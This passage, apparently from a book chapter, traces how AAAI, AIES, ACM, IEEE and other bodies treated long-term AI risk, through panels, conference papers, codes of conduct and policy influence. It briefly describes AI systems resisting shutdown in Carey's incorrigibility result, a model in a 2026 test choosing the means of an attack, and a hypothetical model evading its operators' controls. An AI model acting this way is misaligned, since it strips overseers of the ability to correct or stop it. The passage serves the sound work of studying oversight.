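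So public anxiety was part of the reason for the panel, as it later was for IEEE's initiative. AAAI was a little more open-minded in its terms of reference than IEEE SA, which promised "diminishing fear". AAAI told the panel to look into both the "myths and potential realities" behind the anxiety.

AAAI chose its 25 panellists, whereas anyone could join IEEE's initiative. Nearly all the panellists were well-known AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun. None worked for MIRI (then called the Singularity Institute) or the Future of Humanity Institute, where people were most worried about superintelligence. The panel therefore judged the argument for that concern without its main supporters.

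The panel split into three groups, which talked by phone and email for several months. On 21 and 22 February 2009, 19 of the members met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the safety of recombinant DNA, genetic material that scientists combine from different sources. (The Asilomar Principles of 2017 take their name from the same place.)

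The chairs liked the association with the biologists' 1975 meeting but did not want anyone to overstate the similarity. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) pointed out that the biologists had met urgently, during a moratorium on their research, because they had recently learned to modify genes. AI, by contrast, had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its researchers openly said they found the pace somewhat disappointing.

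### What the panel concluded

Panellists presented their findings in July 2009 at IJCAI, a large international AI conference, and the chairs published an interim report in August.

David McAllester chaired the group on pace and control, which covered the same subjects as the later AGI chapter. After its members read earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about that idea, a coming singularity and the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The group thought that the public, novelists and futurists dwelt on utopia or catastrophe and overlooked the many ordinary problems of putting AI to use. It suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. It also wanted to shift attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

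This attitude was reasonable for an AI researcher in 2009. The field had a long history of overpromising, and computers still struggled to recognise everyday objects in photographs. Anyone who claims that machines will soon redesign themselves has the burden of proof, and nobody had offered a working example of even the first step.

The group's members nevertheless agreed that more research would be valuable on how to understand and verify the full range of a complex system's behaviour, to reduce surprises. Some also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly, distinguish its possible forms and study the risks of each. IEEE's Version 1 similarly demanded that AI be "verifiably safe".

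Milind Tambe's group was originally supposed to study "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing". By August the chairs described its subject as "shorter-term challenges", and they did not forecast when anything might happen. The group recommended research on privacy, on machines that can explain their "reasoning, goals, and uncertainties", and on smooth handovers between automatic and human control.

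The panel also worried about criminals and hostile governments. Horvitz and Selman wrote that future malware might learn a great deal about particular people and then secretly act against them, though they knew of no such case. That was a good prediction, but Tambe's group considered attacks directed by people and McAllester's considered machines out of control, which made it easy to miss an attack that involved both. The model's attack in the UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026 involved both, since people set the goal and the model apparently chose the means.

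David Waltz chaired the group on ethics and law, which asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did costly and unexpected damage, for instance when choosing a medical treatment or a weapon's target. It also asked what would happen when machines appeared to care about people but felt nothing. Fifteen years later, IEEE published a standard on machines that imitate empathy.

### Reassurance without analysis

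People who took the danger from superintelligence seriously later complained that they could find nothing from the panel to justify its position. They had a point, because Horvitz and Selman called radical outcomes unlikely but did not say how unlikely, over what period, or which step in Good's argument was wrong. They described their report as interim because the panel had not yet issued its final one. It kept the title *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* when a book of essays reprinted it three years later (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), and AAAI's page about the panel still offers only the interim report, some slides and a newspaper article.

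The order of the recommendations is also a problem. Some panellists wanted technical work to improve understanding of how likely an intelligence explosion was, but the group proposed to start telling the public that it was unlikely. Scepticism would have justified saying that nobody had made a convincing case for the danger, but "low likelihood" is a stronger claim that needed its own argument.

Horvitz and Selman did call the report a high-level summary, and a summary of a two-day meeting cannot contain a full analysis. Selman gave a more revealing defence in *Intelligence Explosion*, his slides for a later talk. He recalled a general feeling in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. The warnings came from outside the field and seemed "too alarmist". Five years later a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machine perception was finally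 starting to work.

On this account, the panel responded sensibly to the evidence it had. To their credit, its members changed their views when the evidence changed, which few people who have made public predictions about AI have done. But this also means that the panel's reassurance depended on AI continuing to progress slowly, and the panel did not tell the public so. It could have named developments that would make it reconsider, such as reliable computer vision. Selman later served on the IEEE committee that gave AI teams similar advice, to decide in advance which events should trigger a review.

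A response printed with the 2012 reprint expressed less concern. It distinguished the singularity from dangers such as climate change and said that "no one need cry in the wilderness for help on this", because more and more people would become involved, mostly for happy reasons. More people did become involved, but it is less clear that their reasons were mostly happy.

The panel was a failure as public relations. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists press coverage that includes a *New York Times* article of 25 July 2009, headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". This was close to the opposite of what most of the panel thought. Alan Winfield had the same trouble that year with *Sunday Times* coverage about killer robots.

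The panel's most lasting result was Horvitz's AI100 study, which Stanford University runs. Horvitz (2014) traced the study back to the panel in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike the panel, which was a single assessment, AI100 has a new group of experts report every five years on the state of AI and its effects.

### From workshops to a conference

AAAI returned to the subject in workshops, small meetings attached to its main conference. At a workshop on AI and ethics in Austin in January 2015, researchers from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute presented the paper that introduced the term "corrigibility". *AI, Ethics, and Society, Papers from the 2017 AAAI Workshop* (Walsh, 2017) collects the papers from another workshop, held in San Francisco in February 2017.

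AAAI and ACM then gave the 2017 workshop's name to a larger event, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which first met in New Orleans from 1 to 3 February 2018, just before AAAI's main conference. ACM SIGAI, ACM's special interest group on AI, said the two societies had partnered to deal with the issues "in a scientific context". ACM had many more members than AAAI, covered computing beyond AI, and was revising its code of ethics at the time.

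Francesca Rossi of IBM chaired the programme for AI, Jason Furman of Harvard for jobs, Gary Marchant of Arizona State University for law, and Huw Price of Cambridge for philosophy. Price had attended the workshop in The Hague on IEEE's AGI chapter, so someone who cared about superintelligence chaired one of the four subjects. The reviewers included Selman, Shahar Avin, Stephen Cave, Victoria Krakovna (a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute) and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and one of the best-known academics to warn about loss of control.

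Reviewers accepted 61 of the 162 papers submitted, or 38%, according to *Proceedings of the 2019 AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2019). Over 300 people attended, and registration sold out.

People from IEEE's initiative took part in AIES, so the two were not really rivals. John Havens organised and moderated a panel in New Orleans on who sets the standards for AI, a month before the original deadline for comments on Version 2. Winfield had a paper on "the dark side of ethical robots", and Raja Chatila co-wrote another, "Ethics by Design: Necessity or Curse?".

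The conference opened with a free public evening panel at Tulane University on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". The panel's description in AIES's *Program Guide* (2018) mentions value alignment, bias, the handling of data, regulation and the loss of jobs, but not superhuman intelligence. The speakers were Furman, the philosopher Paula Boddington, the ethicist Wendell Wallach and Peter Stone, a roboticist who had been on the 2008–2009 panel. None of the four was known mainly for work on superintelligence.

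### How many papers dealt with long-term risk

A count of the accepted papers gives a better idea of what people at AIES were working on. A strict count includes papers whose titles mention AGI, superintelligence, catastrophic or existential risk, or a problem specific to controlling very capable systems, such as corrigibility. A looser count adds papers whose titles are about AI races, large accidents or long-term strategy, since people who write on these subjects often have catastrophe in mind.

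| | Papers | Share of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 1 | 1.6% |
| Looser rule | 4 | 6.6% |

Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" is the only paper that meets the strict rule. The looser rule adds papers by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the risks of an AI race, Matthijs Maas on "normal AI accidents", and Ross Gruetzemacher on AI strategy and policy. Titles are a crude guide, since a paper on transparency or bias could briefly discuss superintelligence, but the result is not close enough for this to change it. IEEE's AGI chapter made up 4.1% of the committee chapters in Version 2, which had come out two months earlier. AIES gave the subject less than half that share by the strict rule and about one and a half times that share by the looser one.

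The conference had encouraged papers on long-term risk. Its call for papers included "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" among 12 suggested topics, and its six sponsors included the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on human extinction. It isn't known how many of the 101 rejected papers were about long-term risk. The shortage probably arose because few people worked on the subject in 2017, and those who did had other places to publish. Hostility is an unlikely explanation, since Price was a chair and Russell was a reviewer.

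Carey's paper is still a good example of what a conference can do that a guideline can't. It concerns cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a model in which a robot must work out what a person wants. Such a robot seems to have a good reason to let people stop it. If a nurse reaches for the night robot's switch, the robot can infer that it was about to do something she would dislike, so stopping serves its own goal.

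Carey showed that this reason can disappear if the programmers make a mistake in how the robot represents people's wishes. A robot that is wrongly certain of what the nurse wants learns nothing from her attempt to stop it, so it carries on. Carey had found a way that a promising approach to the corrigibility IEEE's committee asked for could fail. Anyone working on a standard for shutdown would need to know this, although the finding could not itself have been written into a standard.

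Carey gave the talk in a session called "value alignment", along with two papers on moral values and preferences and one about a robot that learns social norms for moving around people. Both meanings of alignment from *Ethically Aligned Design* appeared in the same hour. Each session had four ten-minute talks followed by a 20-minute discussion among the authors, which encouraged people to compare the two meanings.

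AIES also reached companies that IEEE's consultation had not. Google, DeepMind and Facebook did not appear on the list of commenters on Version 2. DeepMind's ethics group sponsored AIES in 2018 and paid for a reception, and AIES's *Program Guide* (2019) names Google, Facebook and Amazon as sponsors of the second conference. Sponsorship is cheap for companies of that size, so it shows only that they wanted to be there. The two organisations concerned with catastrophic risk sponsored the conference again in 2019, as two of ten sponsors.

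Later AIES papers tried to reconcile long-term safety with present-day ethics. But in AAAI's next big report, published in 2025, Russell and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University named AIES as one of the conferences that had grown out of the community "more concerned with immediate harms". Russell had reviewed papers for the first AIES, and Conitzer had been on its steering committee.

### AAAI asks again in 2025

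That report came from a second presidential panel, which Rossi convened near the end of her term as AAAI's president. She and 24 other researchers worked on it from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025. Seven of them had also served on Horvitz's panel, including Horvitz and Selman. The report covered 17 topics, among them AI agents, the environment and the role of universities. AGI had its own chapter, and so did ethics and safety.

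In the ethics and safety chapter of AAAI (2025), Conitzer and Russell raised much the same concerns as IEEE's AGI committee had in 2016, including badly specified objectives and self-preservation. They called loss of control "the obvious consequence of making machines more capable than humans" and quoted Alan Turing, who expected it in 1951.

| | 2008–2009 panel | 2025 panel |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Long-term futures | 17 topics, including AGI |
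| Loss of control | Overall scepticism | A prominent concern, with the argument set out |
| Present and future harms | Separate groups; attention should move to the shorter term | One chapter; both need a "unified approach" |
| Opinions from outside the panel | None published | A survey of 475 people |

The change is striking, though some of it is because Russell wrote the chapter on safety. One of the sceptical panellists would have written it differently, just as the AGI chapter would have been different without MIRI. But AAAI's president chose Russell, which would have been hard to imagine in 2009.

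Conitzer and Russell also explained why AAAI's members had avoided the subject for so long. AI had been through several "winters", when funding and respect collapsed after researchers promised too much. Researchers who stayed in the field learned not to speculate about the future, and philosophers such as Bostrom did it instead. This explanation fits Selman's memory of warnings from outside the field and suggests that the 2009 panel's scepticism was partly professional habit.

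Conitzer and Russell thought the division between "ethics" and "safety" people was misleading, since AI can already be unsafe and it would be immoral to build something with a significant chance of wiping out humanity. The two communities had also worked together against autonomous weapons for years. They welcomed a new body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose first conference in February 2025 drew 700 people. That was more than twice the attendance of the first AIES, which was held seven years earlier with much the same ambition.

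Many of their research questions repeat the AGI committee's concerns. They asked whether AI projects should go through ethics review, as medical research does, and what might be "early warning signs" that systems were escaping human control. The committee had gone further in 2016 by recommending review boards and agreed triggers. They also asked what would count as "failsafe AI", eight months after IEEE had published a standard on fail-safe design. Karen Myers, who wrote the report's chapter on evaluation, named three notable frameworks for assessing trustworthy AI, from the European Union, the American standards agency NIST and ISO, but no IEEE standards.

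### What the survey found

Of the 475 people who answered AAAI's survey, 67% were academics and just over half were in North America. Their answers on AGI drew more press attention than the rest of the report.

The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reported that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Seventy per cent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, but 82% thought AGI developed by private companies should be under public control. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* added that 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing AGI.

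The writer took the last figure as a sign that most experts see AGI as a distraction from better-defined goals. But people who think AGI is possible and dangerous would also put acceptable risk first, so the figure could equally reflect their views. The 76% is similarly ambiguous because it concerns one method of reaching AGI, and a respondent might expect a different method to work within ten years. None of these figures measures how many AI researchers expected a catastrophe.

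A smaller group answered the questions on ethics and safety, about 160 people or a third of those who took the survey, judging by the published percentages. They chose this subject, so they probably cared about it more than most. Their most pressing ethical concerns were misinformation (75%), privacy (59%) and responsibility (49%). Over half thought that people working on short-term and long-term problems should coordinate better, and 76% thought joint conferences were a good way to bring them together.

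The 76% who doubted scaling deserve some of the same caution as the 2009 panel. AI100, the study that grew out of that panel, published its third report in November 2026. Sheila McIlraith, who was at Asilomar in 2009, now chairs its standing committee, and Michael Wooldridge of AAAI's 2025 panel led the report. Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announced a talk by Wooldridge on why "the field's own insiders" had underestimated how far scaling would go. Yet the third report concludes that scaling is now reaching its limits, according to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026).

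The researchers who consider long-term risk remote may be right this time. But AI was resolving famous open problems in mathematics at record speed that autumn, and AI researchers had underestimated their own field in 2009 and again in 2021. That a majority of them consider the risk remote is therefore weak evidence for someone deciding how seriously to take it.

### Whether conferences did better than guidelines

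AAAI paid attention to long-term risk for longer than IEEE did. It returned to the subject in 2015, 2018 and 2025, and its members took the danger more seriously over that time. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presented AAAI's December 2025 video discussion of AGI, between Horvitz, Russell and the computer scientist Holger Hoos, as the first in a series. IEEE published its AGI chapter twice, then left it out of the final text and has not restored it.

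One reason is that AAAI was risking less. Reviewers accept a paper for AIES if they judge it good enough to discuss, and acceptance doesn't mean that AAAI or ACM agrees with it. The 2025 report has a notice that its findings are only the opinions of the panel's members. IEEE's drafts had similar disclaimers, and IEEE readily published the AGI chapter in them. Its difficulties began when it had to accept a text as an institution. AAAI never had to do so, because it never tried to turn its discussions into guidance that members were expected to follow.

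People can also change their minds more easily across a series of meetings than in a single published document. Selman could chair a sceptical panel in 2009, help write IEEE's AGI chapter in 2016 and join another AAAI panel in 2024 without anyone having to withdraw anything. IEEE could have revised its First Edition, but it would have had to reopen a finished document and get it approved again.

AAAI deserves only part of the credit for this persistence. By Selman's account, its members changed their minds because computer vision began to work, which would have happened without any panel. Outsiders such as Bostrom had kept the argument going while AAAI was telling people not to worry. If IEEE's volunteers had been AI researchers who watched the technology improve every year, they might have insisted on keeping their chapter too.

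The conference route was also no better at getting anyone to act. A nursing home can require its supplier to reach level 3 on IEEE's transparency scale, but an AIES paper gives it no comparable requirement to put in a contract. AAAI's panels recommended research and did not ask companies to do anything that an outsider could check. This hardly mattered for corrigibility, which needed research, and Carey's result was more useful than another recommendation. But review boards needed somebody to write rules and persuade companies to adopt them, and in 2025 AAAI was still asking whether AI research should have such boards.

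## What professional codes of conduct changed

People who join ACM, IEEE or AAAI agree to follow a code of conduct, while reading an IEEE report or attending a conference involves no such commitment. If professional bodies can act on AI risk through their members, a code is the obvious way. ACM and IEEE both revised their codes while the Global Initiative was drafting *Ethically Aligned Design*, and both added wording about AI.

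### ACM's code, 1992 and 2018

ACM's previous code dated from 1992. By the time ACM began to revise it, many of the questions reaching its ethics committee concerned AI, machine learning and robotics, according to its magazine, Communications of the ACM. ACM published three drafts for comment, and its council adopted the new code on 22 June 2018.

In its 1992 *Code of Ethics*, ACM already asked members to analyse the risks of computer systems and report dangers, but it also told them to examine an incident thoroughly before "reporting violations" and to make sure their assessment of the risk was "credible". ACM (2018) changed "violations" to "risks" and asked only for a careful assessment. The new wording suits AI better, because an engineer may have good reason to worry about a system long before anybody has broken a rule.

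The main addition is that members should take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". The night robot, for example, may learn habits from residents in its second month that it did not have in its first, so a maker who sold it and never checked on it again would be ignoring this rule.

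The rule has a gap for more capable systems because it applies only to deployment. A company that trained a dangerous system and let only its own staff use it could say it had not deployed anything.

Most of ACM's code describes what a professional "should" do. (The older *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice*, a joint code with the IEEE Computer Society, uses "shall".) The duty to report issues that might result in "major risk" is one of the few that use "must", but members only have to report them to "appropriate parties", which could mean a manager. If managers do nothing, it "may be necessary" to blow the whistle.

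For systems that become part of society's infrastructure, ACM also gave members a duty to ensure that standards of care are developed where none exist. IEEE's P7000 series was an attempt to develop such standards.

In January 2019 AAAI, the society of AI researchers, adapted ACM's code instead of writing its own rules from what its panels had discussed. Most of its changes replaced "computing professional" with "AI professional", and it kept the passage on machine learning word for word. AAAI therefore had a rule against deploying some unpredictable systems two months before IEEE published its First Edition without the AGI chapter.

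### IEEE's code, 2017 and 2020

IEEE's code is much shorter. When the Global Initiative began, the version in force was from November 2013 and did not mention AI (IEEE, 2013). In November 2017, a month before Version 2 of Ethically Aligned Design came out, the board voted unanimously to change the code.

Since then, IEEE has asked members to "strive to comply with ethical design" and to improve people's understanding of new technologies, "including intelligent systems". IEEE (2020) revised the code again, mainly to add rules on privacy, harassment and retaliation, but did not change the wording on AI.

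| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ACM: reporting danger | Assess "violations" thoroughly and credibly | Assess "risks" carefully |
| ACM: machine learning | No mention | "Extraordinary care" |
| ACM: unpredictable systems | Analyse possible risks | Reassess often, or do not deploy |
| IEEE: public safety | Make decisions consistent with it | Hold it "paramount" |
| IEEE: AI | No mention | Improve understanding of "intelligent systems" |
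| IEEE: people who report violations | No rule on retaliation | No retaliation (from 2020) |

The phrase "ethical design" is close to the title of the initiative's report, and interest in AI ethics inside and outside IEEE helped bring about the 2017 revision. The revision is one of the few places where the initiative probably affected what IEEE asks of all its members.

The change to IEEE's code was small. The only clause that mentions AI is about explaining it rather than making it safe. The clause that matters most for a dangerous system, "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public", was in the code before IEEE began drafting a report on AI.

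Both codes predate ChatGPT, and ACM still lists its 2018 text as current. Some other bodies have revised their codes more recently. The British-based Institution of Civil Engineers, for example, overhauled its code in April 2026, partly because of AI (ICE, 2026).

### People and the things they build

In Version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design*, the IEEE Global Initiative's committee on autonomous weapons said that codes of conduct had a loophole, because professional bodies hold members to certain values but often do not apply those values to "the artifacts and agents they create". For example, an engineer who was honest, treated colleagues fairly and refused bribes could still design an armed drone too small to trace.

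The committee proposed that every code should govern a member's choice to work on technologies "deemed threatening to humanity". It also wanted professional bodies to help members find out whether their work broke international humanitarian law. Weapons were its main concern, but the wording of the first proposal would cover any dangerous AI. That proposal would have constrained somebody building a superintelligence more than any other proposal in *Ethically Aligned Design*.

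The difficulty with this proposal is that IEEE would have had to decide which of its members' jobs threatened humanity, and it never gave final approval to a chapter on superintelligence.

The loophole was also smaller than the committee suggested, since an engineer who takes responsibility for public safety can hardly ignore what the product does. ACM narrowed it further in 2018 by requiring those responsible for a system that intentionally causes harm to make sure that the harm is "ethically justified". Communications of the ACM explained that this allowed for cases such as self-defence and a just war. A weapons engineer can therefore comply by concluding that the weapon is justified, and in practice the engineer makes that judgement alone.

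Britain's national standards body published BS 8611, its guide to the ethical design of robots, in April 2016, the same month IEEE launched the Global Initiative. The guide adapts the method safety engineers use to prevent physical injuries. Designers list "ethical hazards", estimate the risk from each, and reduce it. One hazard of the night robot is that a lonely resident may come to believe it cares about her. To reduce that risk, its designers might give it a less human voice and then ask residents what they think it feels.

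BS 8611 applies ethical principles to products, as IEEE's autonomous weapons committee wanted. But it is only guidance, so companies face no penalty for ignoring it. It also treats people, not robots, as the responsible agents.

The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), Japan's counterpart to AAAI, went further and gave duties to AI itself. Under *The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence Ethical Guidelines* (2017), members accept responsibility for "keeping AI under control". If they identify a potential danger, they must warn "all of society" effectively, a much stronger duty than telling the appropriate parties. Article 9 requires AI to follow the same policies as members if it is to become "a member or a quasi-member of society".

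Matsuo (2017), who chaired the society's ethics committee, explained that Article 9 was meant to start a discussion. He compared it to Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics and thought people who had grown up with cartoons such as *Astro Boy* could easily imagine AI as a member of society.

The article extends JSAI's rules, which were written for people, to machines in a single sentence, and the results are odd if it is taken literally. An AI that followed the rule on control would help people keep it under control, which is close to corrigibility. But the AI would also have to "always strive for self-improvement", as JSAI members must, and IEEE's AGI committee thought rapid self-improvement was one of the events that should trigger a special review.

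Matsuo acknowledged that the society had no immediate plan to check whether anyone's research conformed to the guidelines. Like IEEE SA, the society also wanted to reassure people, and Matsuo quoted with approval a professor who thought it important to show the public that AI researchers "are not mad scientists".

### Whether reading a code changes decisions

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, ran an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on ACM's code, saw a short version and could open the full text.

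All participants then considered 11 situations, and for each they chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. In one, a developer could copy company data to a personal drive to keep working at home, or stay late at the office. Most of the situations came from a programmers' forum and an earlier study of business students.

The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any of the 11 situations. The result was the same when the researchers left out the students who had barely looked at the code.

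One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made diesel cars run more cleanly when it detected an emissions test. Of the professionals who had seen the code of conduct, 21 out of 49 (43%) were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 out of 56 (38%) of those who had not. Those who had seen the code were thus slightly more willing, though the difference could easily be chance. Both results are worrying because AI safety also depends on developers who refuse to build systems that behave well only when they are being tested.

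The experiment does not prove that codes are useless. With groups of about 50 people, it would probably detect a difference of 30 percentage points but would usually miss a difference of 10. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested whether ACM's code adds anything to a general appeal to ethics. It measured what people said they would do in a fictional job after a few minutes with the text. A code might work more slowly, through teaching or colleagues who expect one another to follow it.

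Earlier research, mostly on managers and business students, is more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. Many of those codes belonged to an employer or a university, which can dismiss or expel people who break them, and that may explain some of the difference.

News stories looked more promising. None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen case would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. This comparison was not randomised, so students who follow the news may simply be more careful. Still, the result gives some support to Marc Böhlen's suggestion, in the comments on Version 2, of a public database of AI failures.

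### What happens to a member who breaks the code

ACM receives 5 to 10 complaints a year under its code of ethics, of which 2 to 5 are within its scope and have enough evidence for an investigation, according to Communications of the ACM (2023). ACM has over 100,000 members, so this is at most about one investigation a year for every 20,000 members. It also receives around 100 complaints a year about publications, such as plagiarism. The magazine's example of a code of ethics violation, a conflict of interest at an event outside ACM, has little to do with unsafe AI systems.

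ACM can bar people from its conferences, journals and committees. It keeps a database of these sanctions, which organisers checked nearly 400,000 times in its first year or so, and it has sometimes told an offender's employer. It can also expel members, and it expelled one after a years-long investigation into scientific misconduct. These penalties are serious for an academic who needs to publish and attend conferences, but they may hardly affect an engineer at an AI company.

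Investigations are expensive too. *Communications of the ACM* reported legal and investigative fees of more than $125,000 for the second half of 2022. Lawyers also warned ACM that publishing more about its findings carried a significant risk of defamation claims. Volunteers do most of the work. The *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* (Wolf, 2024) lists 21 committee members, about four from industry, and dozens of meetings on complaints in a year. The committee was also exploring how the code might apply to AI ethics and to people outside ACM, with $5,000 budgeted for each project.

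Doctors have more to fear from a complaint than software engineers do, because a regulator can take away the licence they need to practise. Most software engineers do not need a licence. American states license engineers, but most exempt people who work on their own employer's products. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, and ACM opposed licensing them the following year, arguing that it was premature and would not make software more reliable. A national licensing exam opened in 2013, but only 81 people took it in five sittings, and the examiners dropped it in 2019.

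ACM's objection to licensing software engineers was reasonable, since a licence should certify that somebody knows how to do the job safely, and engineers did not agree on what that knowledge was. The objection applies even more strongly to advanced AI, where nobody yet knows how to guarantee corrigibility, so an exam could not test for it. But without licences, a software engineer whom ACM expels can continue in the same job.

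### A member with a dangerous system

An engineer who belongs to ACM, IEEE and the Japanese society would have different duties under each code if a model she was working on started to evade its operators' controls and her managers wanted to continue the work. Under IEEE's code, she should promptly disclose the danger, though the code does not specify to whom. Under ACM's, she must report it to the appropriate parties and may need to blow the whistle if they do nothing. Under the Japanese society's, she must warn the public.

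She therefore has a clear duty to speak but a much weaker duty to stop. None of the three codes explicitly requires her to leave the project. ACM's comes closest, with its rule on deployment and its advice that "the best option may be to not implement the system" when harm is predictable or unavoidable.

If someone working on dangerous AI keeps quiet, a professional body can act only if it finds out another way, and most of the evidence is inside the company. The codes therefore constrain people only as far as they are willing to comply.

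Codes of conduct are more useful to an engineer who already wants to object. McNamara and colleagues mention that a code can give employees a reason to refuse unethical work, and ACM allows members to take confidential evidence of a violation of its code to the "appropriate authorities". The law may not protect a member who does this. An engineer can also tell her manager that releasing a model would violate her profession's published rules. That objection is harder to dismiss than a private doubt, but the manager can still give the work to someone else.

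## Who used Ethically Aligned Design, and what became of its recommendations

IEEE can expel members who break its code of ethics, but following *Ethically Aligned Design* is voluntary, so its influence depends on what governments and companies chose to do with it. Several cited it, but it is harder to show that anyone copied a provision from it, and harder still that anyone built a system differently because of it.

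In the First Edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, the IEEE Global Initiative wrote that earlier versions had informed its work with the United Nations, the European Commission, the OECD and "many national and municipal governments", with "tangible and visible results". Its notes give three examples: draft guidelines from an EU expert group, policy work at the UN and the OECD, and a guide for designers from IBM. The notes do not name any national or municipal governments.

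### The EU's expert group

The best-documented case is that of the European Commission, which had asked the 52 members of its High-Level Expert Group on AI to write guidelines on AI ethics. IEEE said that the group's draft "explicitly mentions EAD as a major source of their inspiration". But in the passage that explains its principles, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) mentions Version 2 of EAD only in a footnote.

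The experts took their principles from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, which had collected principles from six documents. Version 2 was one of the six, as were the Asilomar Principles and a House of Lords report. AI4People sorted the principles under four headings from medical ethics (do good, do no harm, respect people's autonomy, be fair) and added a fifth, that AI should operate transparently. Judging by the draft's figures, there were 45 principles in all, five of them from Version 2.

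IEEE contributed indirectly, as one of several sources, to a text that the EU group adopted. Its contribution came from the general principles, because AI4People did not survey the AGI chapter. AI4People still encountered superintelligence in the Asilomar Principles, but none of the five headings mentions it.

IEEE's volunteers may have had more influence through their work in other groups than through Ethically Aligned Design itself. AI4People's authors included Raja Chatila, who chaired the Global Initiative, and Francesca Rossi and Virginia Dignum, who sat on its executive committee. However, *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI* traces the expert group's principles to the EU's own Charter of Fundamental Rights, which covers dignity and equality and would have led the group to similar conclusions without IEEE.

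The draft was not binding, and the Commission did not adopt it as its official position, so even a provision copied word for word would have been only advice.

### The OECD

The OECD's member governments adopted its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019. It was the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and G20 leaders welcomed a set of principles drawn from it a month later.

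People from IEEE helped to prepare the OECD's AI Principles. A group of more than 50 experts met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the OECD lists Konstantinos Karachalios of IEEE SA as a member. Two other people from IEEE contributed, including Ali Hessami, who chaired the group writing IEEE 7000. Jack Clark of OpenAI and Verity Harding of DeepMind attended as invited experts, which brought IEEE into discussion with two companies that had not commented on Version 2 of Ethically Aligned Design.

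It is less clear what IEEE's participation changed. The preamble acknowledges "important work" in other international forums but names none. The responsible OECD committee approved the text in mid-March 2019, the month the First Edition came out, so any influence had to come through the drafts or the people who took part. Desmond's *IEEE Initiative on Ethical Design Is Making Headway* mentions an OECD paper that described a "close affinity" between the two organisations' work, since both wanted AI to serve human well-being and to be transparent, accountable and safe.

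By then, though, almost everyone wanted that. John Havens told Desmond that there were "maybe 80" documents of principles on AI ethics. When so many documents share the same principles, finding one principle in two of them is weak evidence that either copied the other. A shared unusual provision would be better evidence, but the OECD's principles have nothing like the AGI committee's list of events that should trigger a special review.

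The OECD moved closer to the AGI chapter when it revised the Recommendation in 2024. The revised text calls for mechanisms, "as appropriate", that let people override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. This resembles the part of corrigibility that requires people to be able to intervene, but it does not address systems that try to stop them. The OECD attributed the revision to developments in technology and policy, including generative AI, and did not credit IEEE.

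(The OECD also includes the IEEE Global Initiative's report in its online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Being in a catalogue is useful, but it does not show that anyone has picked up the tool.)

### What IEEE asked of the American standards agency

In April 2022 IEEE commented on the first draft of an AI risk management framework by NIST, the American standards agency. IEEE-USA's *Response to the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) combined comments from IEEE-USA, which represents about 150,000 American members, and IEEE SA. It cited the First Edition, which did not include the AGI chapter from earlier drafts, but made several requests close to that chapter's recommendations.

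| What IEEE asked NIST for in 2022 | Nearest thing in the AGI chapter |
|---|---|
| Possible "red lines" for technologies with severe, long-term effects | Events that trigger a special review |
| Rules on internal whistleblowing about AI risks | Freedom to report bad practice without retribution |
| Guidance on whether a system's objectives match its user's | Well-specified objectives |
| A definition of "controllability" | Corrigibility |
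| Separate evaluation of general-purpose systems | More safety work as systems become more capable |

The request about objectives is the most surprising. IEEE-USA warned that as systems become more capable, people may rely on them without noticing that the systems' outputs serve objectives contrary to the task. This warning is a milder version of the AGI committee's first concern, and IEEE sent it to a government agency three years after leaving the chapter out of the First Edition. IEEE was evidently willing to discuss these problems when it could present them as ordinary risk management.

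IEEE SA also identified a problem with shutdown that the AGI committee had missed. Switching a system off is itself a risk if other systems, or society, have come to depend on it. Even if a system did not resist shutdown, a hospital that no longer trusted it might keep it running because nobody remembered how to do the work without it.

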